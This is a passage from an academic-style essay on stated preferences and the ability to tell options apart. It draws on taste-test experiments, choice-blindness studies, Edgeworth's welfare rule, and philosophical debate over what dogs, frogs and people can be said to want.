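
One reply is that some of the steps must be bad trades. If the subject would pay more than four dollars to undo the whole sequence, then the 400 steps together made her coffee worse by more than four dollars' worth, and at least one of them must have made it worse by more than the cent she received. Her mistake was to assume that a step she couldn't taste made the coffee no worse. This reply assumes that the losses from the steps add up to the loss from the whole sequence. A defender of the circular preferences will deny this, arguing that pain is bad because of how it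 feels, so if two settings feel the same, neither is worse. But "feel the same" can only mean that the man can't tell the two feelings apart when he compares them, so one could still be slightly worse. If it meant that the feelings were identical, the first and last settings would have to feel identical too, because identity is transitive, and they feel very different.

The reply seems right about the value of the steps, but the man can't use it to decide where to stop, because no single step stands out as the bad one. He would do better to try a few widely spaced settings, decide which combination of pain and money he likes best, and commit to stopping there.

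Philosophers disagree about how much transitivity to insist on. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. In *Transitivity and vagueness*, Qizilbash (2005) holds that we can make sense of Larry Temkin's examples challenging the transitivity of "better than" without giving it up.

### Counting noticeable steps across people

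Economists usually treat utility as ordinal, meaning that the numbers show which option a person ranks higher but not by how much. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested a unit for such comparisons, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable".

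Argenziano and Gilboa revive the proposal with semiorders. The coffee drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 11, cup 11 to cup 22, and so on through 36 such steps, while 40 ties in a row take her from cup 0 to cup 400. Any utility function with a fixed threshold that fits her choices must therefore put cups 0 and 400 more than 36 thresholds apart and at most 40. This is far more information than a ranking gives, but it relies on counting every threshold as the same amount of utility, which her choices don't require. Luce allowed the just noticeable difference to vary with the level of utility. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen likewise objected to Armstrong that intransitive indifference does not by itself make utility measurable in this stronger sense. Armstrong answered that he had never claimed to deduce measurability from intransitive indifference, and that he also relied on "other empirical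 facts".

To get from one person to many, Argenziano and Gilboa assume an axiom they call Consistency, under which, if two allocations differ only in what one person receives, society prefers one of them exactly when that person does. Society is then as sensitive to a change in anyone's bundle as that person is, so one noticeable step for anybody counts as one step for society. They prove that social value is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, with each person's utility divided by her own just noticeable difference. Strictly, the sum holds among allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps for each person. If a reserved parking space is worth three noticeable steps to a colleague in a wheelchair and one to a colleague who can walk, society prefers giving it to the first, because the difference of two steps exceeds society's threshold of one.

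The axiom does not justify taking a cent from each of a million people who won't notice and giving the total to one person who will. Yew-Kwang Ng's earlier derivation of Edgeworth's rule, from 1975, starts from the principle that it is good to transfer a cent from someone who doesn't notice the loss to someone who notices the gain. Argenziano and Gilboa find something deceptive in such schemes and add that the losses may become noticeable in the long run, as they do for the woman who accepts a cent per cup.

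They raise an objection to their own rule. Two people share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. One person is a connoisseur who perceives many noticeable steps between the bottles, and the other can hardly tell them apart. The rule gives the exquisite bottle to the connoisseur, who may have acquired her palate only because she could afford good wine. They reply to the objection that this allocation seems unfair because the other person could learn to appreciate wine too. Once the model includes later periods, it can be worth giving him some of the good wine now, so that he notices more later.

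That answer works for tastes that people can train, but the rule has a deeper problem when steps differ in importance from person to person. A wine judge might notice forty steps between the worst bottle and the best and still regard the whole range as a minor pleasure. A man with a dull sense of pain might notice only five between comfort and agony. By Edgeworth's count, moving the judge from the worst wine to the best does eight times as much good as moving the man from agony to comfort. Anyone who rejects that result has to deny that a just noticeable step is worth the same to everybody, and then needs evidence of how much people care besides how finely they discriminate.

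## Tasters who state a preference between samples they cannot tell apart

The triangle test is a standard difference test for food and drink. A taster gets three unmarked samples, two of one product and one of another, and has to pick the odd one out. If she can't taste the difference, she has a one in three chance of being right, even if she is devoted to one of the products. She can also pass the test if she detests both.

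Suppose 30 people take the test with colas A and B, and 15 pick the odd cup. If everyone were guessing, about ten would be right on average, and the chance of 15 or more being right would be only 4.3%. The experimenter therefore has reasonable evidence that at least some of them can taste the difference, but this doesn't show that 15 people can. If a share d of the tasters detect the difference and the rest guess, the expected share of right answers is d + (1 − d)/3. Setting this to one half gives d = 1/4. On that estimate, seven or eight people tasted the difference and another seven or eight guessed correctly, but the experimenter can't tell which people did which. The result also fits a group in which everyone detects the difference a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise. To learn whether a particular drinker can taste the difference, the experimenter has to test her repeatedly. Her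 chance of getting six out of six right by guessing is 1 in 729.

### Three lagers in a Portland bar

In 2009 the food writer Robin Goldstein ran triangle tests on lager at the Green Dragon, a beer bar in Portland, Oregon. He wrote up the results with the economists Johan Almenberg and Anna Dreber, and announced them on his website, Blind Taste, in *Hide the label hide the difference* (2014). They found that drinkers could not distinguish three major brands of European pale lager without seeing the labels. According to Gevirtz's Reuters report, *For Euro pale lagers difference is in label, not taste*, the brands were Heineken, Stella Artois and Czechvar, and 138 volunteers aged 21 to 70 took part.

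Each volunteer took part in one of three rounds, each with a different pair of beers. According to Econlife's *Product differentiation and behavioral economics for beer and colas* (2015), the tasters did slightly better than one in three in the first round and worse than that in the other two. Econlife treats any score above a third as a sign that people tasted a difference. That threshold is too low, because a group that is only guessing will score above a third nearly half the time.

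This result is good evidence that most people in the bar couldn't tell these beers apart after a few sips, but poor evidence that nobody could. If a quarter of drinkers could taste the difference, about half of the 138 answers would have been right, and the experimenters would almost certainly have noticed. If only one drinker in ten could, the expected score would be 40%, and a test of this size would miss the effect about half the time. Goldstein told Reuters that "the products are interchangeable", which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

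As the magazine Money noted, the experimenters in Portland did not collect ratings, so the study doesn't show people stating preferences between beers they can't distinguish. It does give reason to doubt a Heineken drinker who says she buys it for the taste, unless she can show that she is among the one in ten who can tell the beers apart.

### Dog food that tasters disliked and could not name

Being unable to tell two foods apart is easily confused with being unable to identify them. *Can People Distinguish Pâté from Dog Food?* (Bohannon, Goldstein and Herschkowitsch, 2010) describes an experiment in which tasters could tell the samples apart but could not identify which one was dog food.

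At a packed house party in Brooklyn on New Year's Eve 2008, eighteen people who knew that one of five samples was dog food ranked the samples by taste and then said which one they thought it was. Bohannon (2009) reports the experiment in *Gourmet Food, Served by Dogs* and describes the tasters as his friends. His co-authors had put canned dog food and four meat products for humans through a food processor until they all had the consistency of mousse, then chilled the bowls, added parsley and labelled them A to E. Bohannon served them without knowing which was which.

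| Sample | Ranked it best | Ranked it worst | Named it as the dog food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck liver mousse | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Spam | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dog food | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Pork liver pâté | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Liverwurst | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Thirteen of the 18 tasters ranked the dog food last. If all five samples had tasted the same to everyone, that many people would agree on a worst sample in only about one in 80,000 such tastings. Yet only three people correctly identified the dog food, slightly fewer than the average of 3.6 expected from random guessing. Only two of the thirteen who ranked it last identified it. The two people who ranked the dog food best both guessed that the liverwurst was the dog food.

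Bohannon and his co-authors suspect that they caused this themselves by assuring the tasters that the experience would not be disgusting. The tasters may therefore have ruled out whatever they liked least. The individual answer sheets partly fit this explanation, since the tasters seem to have looked for something mediocre. Nobody named their own favourite, only three named the sample they had ranked last, and thirteen named one they had ranked third or fourth.

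The experiment has some weaknesses. The tasters sat in groups of three to five, and although Bohannon asked them not to make faces, he couldn't stop them. The dog food was always in the middle bowl. Neither seems likely to have produced such a lopsided ranking, but a repeat with the bowls in random order would be more convincing.

If the ranking is sound, these people could tell the dog food from duck liver mousse but could not identify it as dog food. An experimenter who had asked only "which is the dog food?" would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't tell the difference. Attributing a preference between samples to a taster requires evidence that she can tell them apart, but she doesn't have to know what either one is. Her preference between the samples may also differ from her preference between the foods when they are named. For example, one of the two people who ranked the dog food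 first might well refuse to eat more after learning what it was.

The evidence here comes from the agreement between tasters. One taster's ranking would show very little, because the rules did not allow ties, and a taster who found all five alike would still have had to rank them.

### Preferences between identical samples

Sensory scientists, who study how people respond to food, test whether tasters state a preference when there is no difference to taste. They serve two samples of the same product, called a placebo pair, and ask which one the taster prefers. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) ran paired tests with more than 2,000 consumers and found that consumers reported preferences even between identical samples.

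Tasters who have to choose between two samples always state a preference, because the test allows no other answer. The same is true of a language model that has to pick one of two tasks. Offering "no preference" as a third answer helps less than one would expect. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, tasters had that option, and a majority still stated a preference for one of two identical samples. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that often only about 20 to 35% of tasters answer "no preference" to such a pair, so about 65 to 80% state a preference that the product can't explain.

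The second study also suggests that most of these preferences come from "demand characteristics", which are features of a test that hint at the answer the tester wants. Setting out two cups and asking which one you prefer implies that they differ. When the researchers changed the instructions and questions to hint that the samples were the same, the share of tasters with false preferences fell to between 10 and 20%, though the samples were as identical as before.

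Some of the tasters may still be reporting their experience correctly. The first mouthful of juice after a dry cracker can be nicer than the second, and the placebo-pair researchers found occasional slight contrast effects from the order of serving. They also call the samples "putatively" identical, since two cups from one carton need not match exactly. A taster who says she enjoyed the first cup more can be right about that, but it would be a mistake to record a preference between products, because both cups contained the same product.

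Jeon and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether the preferences stated in a test are real by comparing them with the answers people give to a placebo pair, when they have no preference. Suppose a company serves its old and new recipes to 200 people, and 80 prefer the new one, 60 prefer the old one and 60 have no preference. If 140 of the 200 also state a preference between two cups of the old recipe, the first result is no evidence that 70% of customers notice the change. The only remaining evidence is the new recipe's lead of 80 to 60, and 140 people choosing at random would produce a gap at least that wide about 11% of the time.

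The baseline can also hide real preferences. If 70 people love the new recipe and 70 love the old, the totals may look like those from a placebo pair. Serving the two recipes again, in unmarked cups and a new order, would help, because people who really like one recipe will mostly choose it again, while people who are making up an answer will repeat their choice about half the time.

A stated preference does not by itself show that the speaker can tell the options apart. Most people will state a preference between identical samples, at least if the question invites it. Reliably choosing the same sample is still evidence that a taster can tell the samples apart, since a taster can't reliably pick the same one of two identical samples unless the tester always serves one of them first.

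### Swapped faces and swapped jam

Placebo pairs do not show whether stated preferences are more trustworthy when the options plainly differ. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

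People caught 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. After the session the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Including these later detections, people caught no more than 26% of the swaps. They did better with unlimited time to choose, but they missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. The experimenters call this failure to notice "choice blindness". They described such a trick as a hypothetical to people who had noticed nothing, and 84% said they would have spotted it.

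The reasons people gave are more relevant to stated preferences than the detection rates are. Raters who didn't know which choices the experimenters had swapped found the explanations for swapped and unswapped choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some explanations fitted only the face that had been swapped in, such as dark hair given as the reason for choosing a woman who was blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of an unsmiling woman said he had picked her for her smile. Many were general enough to suit either face.

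In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment with food. At a stand in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, and chose one of each. The containers had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, so the experimenter could turn one over and serve the rejected sample as the chosen one. The experimenter did this once with each shopper, with either the jam or the tea. Shoppers objected at the time in about 14% of cases. In another 6 or 7% they said afterwards that they had noticed, and in about 12% they said the sample tasted or smelled different the second time but didn't realise it was the other one. Together these make up about a third of cases. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed spirit, shoppers detected no more than half of the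 swaps.

Hall and colleagues maintain that these shoppers could tell grapefruit from cinnamon-apple. The shoppers rated how easy it was to tell the samples apart, and the averages were 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, with no significant difference between shoppers who had missed a swap and those whose samples had not been swapped. These ratings are weaker evidence than Hall and colleagues take them to be, because people given placebo pairs readily report differences that aren't there. A triangle test on the same shoppers would have shown whether they could tell the samples apart. Still, a separate group had rated the mango and Pernod teas as very unlike each other, and it's hard to believe that many shoppers couldn't smell the difference. Johansson and colleagues likewise have no doubt that most participants would have caught the face swaps if they had known to look for them.

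To notice a swap, the shopper has to be able to tell the jams apart, remember her chosen jam well enough to compare it with the one she is now tasting, and make that comparison without any reason to be suspicious. A shopper who misses the swap may therefore still have tasted the difference a minute earlier and chosen because of it.

### What the critics say

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested in 2006 that people might notice more swaps if the choice mattered more to them. Hall and colleagues accept that anyone would notice a swap of the person they were marrying, but they answer that the same objection could be made to almost all psychological research on decisions. They also point out that they had promised half of the shoppers the jam or tea they chose as a gift. This didn't raise the detection rate for jam, and for tea the rate was lower with the gift (20%) than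 without it (46%). The first answer shows only that the objection applies widely. The second is better, but a jar of jam isn't much of an incentive, and the drop for tea needs explaining. Perhaps people are reluctant to find fault with a present. Hall and colleagues think it more likely that some shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed a swap when they hadn't, which would make the true detection rate even lower.

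It seems unlikely that people noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness. The experimenters revealed the trick before asking the final question, and by then the polite answer was probably yes. The shoppers who missed a swap were also no less confident in their choice than the others, and many people seemed really surprised when they learned about it.

Hall and colleagues argue, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that a choice cannot simply reveal an underlying preference if people accept the reverse of their decision as what they wanted. This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A shopper may have slightly preferred the grapefruit, chosen it for that reason, and not cared enough to keep track of it. The jam results support this explanation, because shoppers detected more swaps when they had rated the two jams further apart. The tea results showed no such pattern, so weak preferences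 can't explain all the missed swaps.

The experiments cast more doubt on what people say after choosing. Suppose an interviewer arrives at the stand just after the swap. He hears a shopper explain with conviction why she prefers the jam she is tasting, and he records a preference for cinnamon-apple over grapefruit, although she chose grapefruit two minutes earlier. Her explanation is no evidence of how she made that choice. He can't tell this from how detailed or confident she is, because the explanations people gave for swapped faces were just as detailed and confident.

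But he might not be wrong for long. Hall and colleagues mention further work of theirs in which accepting a swap substantially changed what people preferred when they chose again, and Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) studied the same question with faces in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. If the effect is real, a person can acquire a preference by being told that she already has it. In a later test, she would choose the cinnamon-apple quite reliably, and she would by then be discriminating between the jams in the ordinary way.

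### Whether the tasters prefer the brand

A drinker who fails the triangle test on Heineken and Stella Artois may still say she prefers Heineken. She could well be right, since in a shop she can tell the two apart by the label. People can also care about a product's name or origin for its own sake.

The label may even improve the beer for her. WARC, a marketing publisher, quotes the lager researchers as saying that brand cues "shape the sensory experience of consumption on a fundamental level". The Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew* offers some experimental support for this. It describes tests in which researchers added balsamic vinegar to beer. In the first two experiments, people preferred that beer to the ordinary one if they didn't know about the vinegar or learned about it only after tasting, but not if they learned about it before tasting. The news seems to have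 changed how the beer tasted to them, because if it had only changed what they were willing to say, it should have worked just as well after they drank the beer. A Heineken drinker may likewise enjoy labelled Heineken more than labelled Stella, even if she enjoys the two equally from plain glasses.

But many people would say that they buy a brand because the product is better, and that the name is only a sign of this. Letting buyers compare the products without labels can separate these people from those who want the brand itself. Bronnenberg, Dube and Sanders (2020) did this for *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, using a supermarket's own brands and the leading national brands in three types of food. Shoppers thought they were fairly unlikely to choose the supermarket's product blind, but an overwhelming majority did. Its market share, which was 8% beforehand, rose by 15 percentage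 points in the following week, and the increase later shrank to 8 points.

These shoppers evidently could tell the products apart, so the study doesn't show what people do when brands taste the same. It does show that some buyers preferred the national brand because of a belief about its taste, and stopped preferring it when they lost that belief. The supermarket's product still had less than a quarter of the market in its best week, and the remaining shoppers' reasons are less clear. Some may be attached to the national brand, while others may shop by habit or buy for a family that wasn't at the tasting.

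The appeal to brands can't explain why tasters state preferences in placebo pairs, where both cups are unmarked and hold the same product. It also doesn't support a drinker's claim that Heineken simply tastes better. An observer needs to know only that she can read the label to credit her with preferring the brand. But he can credit her with preferring the taste only if she picks Heineken from unmarked glasses more often than she would by guessing.

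## A dog that cannot tell a bone from a plastic copy

We can ask a Heineken drinker whether she wants the taste or the name, and then test her answer. A dog can't answer, so whoever reports its preference has to choose the words to describe it. Suppose Fido always leaves a biscuit for a bone, wherever his owner puts them down, so he can clearly tell the two apart. But he would leave the biscuit just as readily for a plastic bone coated in meat flavouring, so his owner may not be entitled to say that he prefers "bones" to biscuits.

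If Fido can't tell the copy from a bone by any means, the constitutive requirement rules out a preference between bone and copy. This seems harmless, but his preference for the bone over the biscuit, which nobody doubts he has, is harder to describe. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for beliefs, but their arguments apply to desires and preferences with small changes.

### Stich's dilemma

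Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argued both sides of the question. When a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and later goes to take one, we explain this by saying that he wanted a beer and believed there was some there. When Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and then goes out and paws at the spot, we naturally say that he wanted the bone and believed it was buried there. On the common-sense theory Stich describes, beliefs and desires are whatever states play certain roles. Going without food produces a desire for food, seeing a bone produces a belief about it, and the two together produce digging. Dogs and people are related and behave alike in many ways, so it would be strange if this theory worked for people but not for dogs.

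But Fido does not seem to have the idea of a bone. He presumably has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, or in the collar bone of a blue whale. He can't tell real bones from copies made of plastic and flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant and couldn't be taught, we wouldn't say he had any beliefs or desires about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying. So although we explain the dog's digging by a belief and a desire, we can't say what he believes or desires.

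An agent can want a real bone without being able to tell it from a plastic copy by sight. Most people couldn't tell a good copy from a real bone across a room, but they can still want a real one for soup. They understand the difference, so they can check by asking the butcher or sawing the bone in half, while Fido can rely only on his senses.

### Armstrong's reply

In 1973, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed a solution that relies on a distinction between two ways of reporting what someone thinks. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Sam may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, because he doesn't know that they were the same man. What philosophers call an opaque report must describe Franklin the way Sam thinks of him, while a transparent report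 can use any words that pick out Franklin.

In a passage Stich quotes, Armstrong suggests that we talk about animals loosely. When we say "Fido believes that his master is at the door", we mean that Fido has some canine idea that refers to the same man as our words "his master", another that refers to the door, and a third that applies to much the same pairs of things as our word "at". We don't know what those ideas are, and Armstrong thought that animal psychologists might take generations to find out. On this view, an owner who says that Fido wants the bone is using her own words to identify what he wants, and makes no claim about how he thinks of it.

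Stich first objects that English has no such way of talking. Even in a loose report we can swap only expressions for the same individual, but Armstrong also needs to swap predicates. Suppose Jones believes that the head of his department is going to audit his class. Suppose also that, by coincidence, the people who will audit the class are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. Nobody would conclude that Jones believes his head of department has seen a panda born. Stich admits that this objection is superficial, since Armstrong could invent a verb that works the way he wants.

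Stich's second objection is more serious. Armstrong assumes that each loose report corresponds to a strict one that we have yet to discover, but Stich argues that research could never supply it. Psychologists might complete a list of the shapes, textures and organic molecules that make Fido treat something as a bone. If he then saw an object that fit the list and tensed, "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" would still attribute too much to him. "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him with such-and-such geometry and biochemistry" would be worse, because only someone who knew a good deal of chemistry could believe that. Stich thinks both reports fail because we can say what a creature believes only if it shares a large part of our beliefs on the subject.

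This seems right about Fido's thoughts, but the psychologists' list would still describe his preference very well. His owner could use it to predict which objects he will leave a biscuit for, including ones he has never encountered. She couldn't use it to learn how those objects seem to him, but people who attribute preferences often don't need to know that.

The copies also limit Armstrong's reply. Even a loose report has to refer to the right things, or nearly the right things. The word "bones" does this in a yard without copies, because almost everything Fido treats as a bone is one. If half the objects he digs up are plastic, his owner should use a broader word.

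Stich himself concludes that whether animals have beliefs is moot, or, as he paraphrases his young son, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." We expect a belief to interact with desires and perceptions in the usual way, and we expect to be able to say what its content is. The beliefs of people around us meet both expectations. Dogs have states that meet only the first, and our concept of belief doesn't settle whether those states count as beliefs. If we require content that we can state, we have to deny beliefs to remote ancestors and descendants whose picture of the world is too unlike ours, but if we drop that requirement, we have to accept beliefs that are neither true nor false.

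Desires can be satisfied or unsatisfied, though they are not true or false. If Fido wanted a bone, an owner who gives him the plastic copy has cheated him, even if he gnaws it contentedly for hours. If he wanted something that smells like a bone and feels like one between his teeth, he got what he wanted. The second description of his desire seems better as long as nothing he does, then or later, suggests that the copy disappointed him.

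### How finely to describe what he wants

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen read Stich as arguing that we are justified in crediting animals with beliefs only if we can justify crediting them with specific ones, and that we can't. They reject both premises. An observer can find out that an animal has something like beliefs by checking how flexibly it uses what it has learned, even without knowing the content of those beliefs. Piping plovers lure predators away from their nests by pretending to have a broken wing. They can learn that a particular person is harmless, but this only changes what sets off the display, and a state that serves a single response is not much like a belief. Vervet monkeys, by contrast, use what they know about social relations in many different actions.

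Starzak and Newen also point out that we describe even people's beliefs approximately. In an example they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican, but the report still explains why he is crying. The example gives less support to Fido's owner's use of "bone", because "Mexican" still picks out the right teacher, while "bone" misleads when there are plastic copies about by leading us to expect that Fido will refuse them.

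Allen (2001) says in *Intentionality* that we can do better than approximate a dog's beliefs. With good data on what dogs and humans can discriminate, an observer could describe a dog's belief in human words and state which implications of those words don't apply. Someone who says that Fido believes a squirrel ran up the tree could add that Fido has no idea squirrels are related to rats. The sentences would be long-winded, but this method avoids Stich's trouble with the list of molecules, because the observer starts from an ordinary word and removes some of its implications instead of crediting the dog with knowledge of chemistry.

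Experiments can show which details to drop from a description of what a dog wants. Suppose Fido wants one kind of thing and ignores everything else. The descriptions below all fit a dog that takes ordinary leg bones, but they predict different responses to more unusual objects.

| What Fido wants | Flavoured plastic copy | Unflavoured plastic copy | Bone from the middle ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bones | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |
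| Things shaped like leg bones | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Things that smell of bone | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |

The dog in Stich's story craves the flavour and rejects very small bones, so he would presumably take the flavoured copy and leave the other two objects. No row in the table fits that choice. The description "things big enough to chew that smell of bone" fits it, but only until someone finds a counterexample, and Stich expects the full description to contain many "either-or" clauses.

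Davidson doubted that there was any principled way to choose among such descriptions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, one could say that Fido believes the cat is in the tree, or equally that he believes the small furry object is in the tallest object in the yard. When two descriptions cover different possible objects, an observer can choose between them by offering the dog an object that only one of them covers. No choice by the dog can distinguish descriptions that cover exactly the same objects, but those descriptions also predict the same choices.

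This suggests that an observer should not describe an agent's preference using distinctions the agent cannot make, because those distinctions would not affect what the agent does. "Fido prefers real bones to biscuits" breaks this rule if "real" is meant to exclude copies that Fido cannot tell from real bones.

### Recognising a bone and recognising it as a bone

In 1976, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and colleagues showed pigeons photographs and trained them to peck differently depending on whether a picture contained a tree. The pigeons responded correctly to distant trees and parts of trees, and they did not mistake celery or a vine climbing a wall for a tree. Pigeons could also learn to pick out pictures containing water or a particular person. Many readers concluded that pigeons have the concept of a tree.

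Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, think this goes too far. They compare the pigeons to a person who learns to sort distributors from other car engine parts by their shape. He may sort those parts without mistakes, but that doesn't mean he has the concept of a distributor. Someone who knows what a distributor does can accept one with an unfamiliar shape, and may be able to reject a dummy that merely looks right. Allen and Hauser call the sorter's ability recognising an X, and it can rest on any cue that happens to accompany Xs. Recognising something *as* an X requires a representation of Xs that is separate from the look or smell used to pick them out.

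Harvester ants carry dead nestmates out to a refuse pile. They respond to chemicals that a decaying body gives off, such as oleic acid, and will also carry out a live nestmate if an experimenter daubs her with oleic acid. In their normal surroundings almost everything that smells of it is dead, so Allen and Hauser accept that ants recognise dead nestmates, but they deny that ants recognise them as dead. People, by contrast, can revise what they count as evidence of death. After the introduction of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, a missing pulse no longer meant that a patient had died.

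By the rule above, we can say only that the ants prefer a nest without that smell, not that they prefer one without corpses. Even that may be too strong. Starzak and Newen treat the removal of corpses as a fixed response to a stimulus, and if they are right, the ants may not be ranking anything.

In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, Allen (1999) later turned the idea of revising one's evidence into a test. He proposes that we may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X if it systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and can learn from those mistakes to discriminate better. He argues that an animal can detect its mistakes only if it has some internal standard to compare its perceptions with. The ants fail because they have only the smell to go by. Young vervet monkeys may pass, since they sometimes give the wrong alarm call for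 a predator and become more accurate over time, although improvement alone doesn't prove that they notice their own mistakes.

This test could change what we say about Fido. Suppose he carries off the plastic copy, gnaws it for ten minutes, drops it, and from then on sniffs every bone carefully before he leaves the biscuit for it. He has then treated the copy as a mistake, which gives his owner a reason to say that he wanted something the copy only seemed to offer. This wouldn't show that he wanted a bone in our sense, since he might have wanted marrow or a certain way of splintering, but it would also be wrong to describe what he wanted as "things that smell of bone".

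Allen calls his proposal empirical. He says it gives good grounds for attributing concepts but does not define them, much as a victim's blood on a man's socks is good evidence of murder but not part of what murder is. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, disagrees. Whether vervets detect their mistakes is an empirical question, but watching vervets could not establish that anything that detects its mistakes may be credited with a concept. Parellada argues that the comparison with the socks fails because detectives already know what murder is, while Allen is proposing what we should count as an animal concept.

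Parellada seems right that the link between the conditions and the concept is not itself an observation. But Allen has a partial answer in his remarks on method in *Intentionality*. Chemists once identified gold by its colour, density and hardness, and if they had insisted on a definition before comparing samples, they would have chosen a bad one. Animal researchers also have samples that almost everyone accepts, adult humans, and can find out how closely other creatures resemble them. But they won't learn from this how much resemblance is enough, and two people who agree about everything Fido does may still disagree about whether to call what he wants a bone.

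### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at flies, and also at small dark pellets flicked past it. We could say that it prefers flies to the leaves and twigs around it, or that it prefers small dark moving things. If a description of a preference should only draw distinctions the agent can make, the second description is correct.

The argument that the frog is after flies is based on evolution. Allen describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that what a state represents depends on what made similar states useful to the creature's ancestors. Bee dances represent the location of nectar because dancing helped earlier bees when the dance matched where the nectar was. Similarly, snapping at small dark things presumably helped the frog's ancestors because many of those things were flies, and it would have been useless if they had all been pellets. On this view, the frog is after flies and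 snapping at a pellet is a mistake, even if the frog never finds out.

This would allow a description much finer than the distinctions the frog can make. But the theory also covers things that have no preferences. When antelopes feed on an African acacia, the tree releases ethylene into the air, and acacias downwind respond by making more tannin, which can poison the antelopes. Allen notes that the ethylene counts as a representation on Millikan's account, though acacias plausibly have no minds. So the history of a response may explain its function without showing that the organism wants anything.

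If a frog sees a fly and a pellet and snaps at whichever is nearer, its behaviour gives no reason to think that it ranks flies above pellets. Its target is better described as "small dark moving things", and flies help explain why frogs evolved to snap at such things. The same problem arises when a program learns to follow a cue that merely accompanied its goal during training.

### Wanting an elm without being able to recognise one

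According to Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, the philosopher Gareth Evans held that nobody can think about a particular object without being able to distinguish it from all other things. A thinker might do this by seeing where the object is, recognising it, or knowing a fact true of it alone. Evans applied this requirement to thoughts about particular objects, not to kinds such as bones. Fido can see where the bone in front of him is, so he may come closer to meeting it than one would expect, although Evans also requires a grasp of what would make it true that this is the object at that place. *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* (2017) defends Evans's argument for the view but acknowledges that it has few followers.

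The best-known argument against demands of this kind comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet when they say "elm" they mean elms. Putnam (1973) attributes this to a division of linguistic labour, in which a speaker can acquire a word without learning to recognise what it applies to, because she can rely on others who can.

Suppose a woman asks a tree nursery for an elm because elms grew on her childhood street. She would be just as pleased with a beech if nobody told her what it was. But she wants an elm, and if the nursery delivers a beech, she hasn't got what she wanted, even if she never finds out. The rule that suited Fido is clearly wrong here, because it implies that she wants a large leafy tree with a certain general look.

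Evans could reply that Putnam's point is about words. Evans distinguished what a speaker's words refer to from what she can think about, and held that she can use a name correctly without being able to think about its bearer. Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, rejects that limit on thought. In a passage that Grush quotes, he writes that someone can think about a person through a proper name without knowing anything that singles that person out. Grush objects that Burge moves from a claim about reference to a claim about thought without argument. A person can repeat a sentence in a language she doesn't understand, and if it contains a name, her words may refer to someone, but she has no belief about him.

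That is a good example, but the woman at the nursery is different. Sainsbury (2025), in *“Adequate Ideas” and Proper Names*, imagines students who first hear of David Hume when a lecturer tells them that he was an eighteenth-century empiricist. Evans would have to say that some of them can now refer to Hume but can't think about him, and Sainsbury sees no such distinction. A student who uses the name intends to refer to the man the lecturer was talking about, and having that intention is already a way of thinking about him. Similarly, the woman who orders an elm, pays for it, and looks forward to seeing it grow seems to be thinking about an elm.

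Still, she can tell elms from beeches by asking. Grush makes a similar point on Evans's behalf, that if thinking of someone "through a name" means thinking of him as the person with that name, then the thinker knows something that singles him out. So the elm case, like that of the colour-blind man who asks for a red apple, counts only against versions of the constitutive requirement that demand sight or unaided discrimination. Almost anyone with a word for each option can meet a version that allows asking which is which.

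### Whether a dog can rely on experts

This reply doesn't apply to Fido as it stands. Putnam's division of labour depends on cooperation between speakers, and in Sainsbury's account a person joins the practice of using a name by intending to use it as the others do. Fido has no word that he uses in that way. If a vet examines the plastic copy and says it is fake, that changes nothing for him, since he was not trying to get whatever vets call a bone.

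Vervet monkeys can act on distinctions that others draw, even without language. A vervet that hears another give the leopard alarm climbs a tree without having seen a leopard. Vervets don't rely on others blindly, since they gradually stop responding to individuals who repeatedly raise false alarms. But this is less than the deference shown by the woman at the nursery. A vervet that ignores an unreliable caller has only learned that the call is a poor guide to danger, whereas the woman treats the experts' use of "elm" as the standard for what she wants, and would accept correction about a tree that looks perfect to her.

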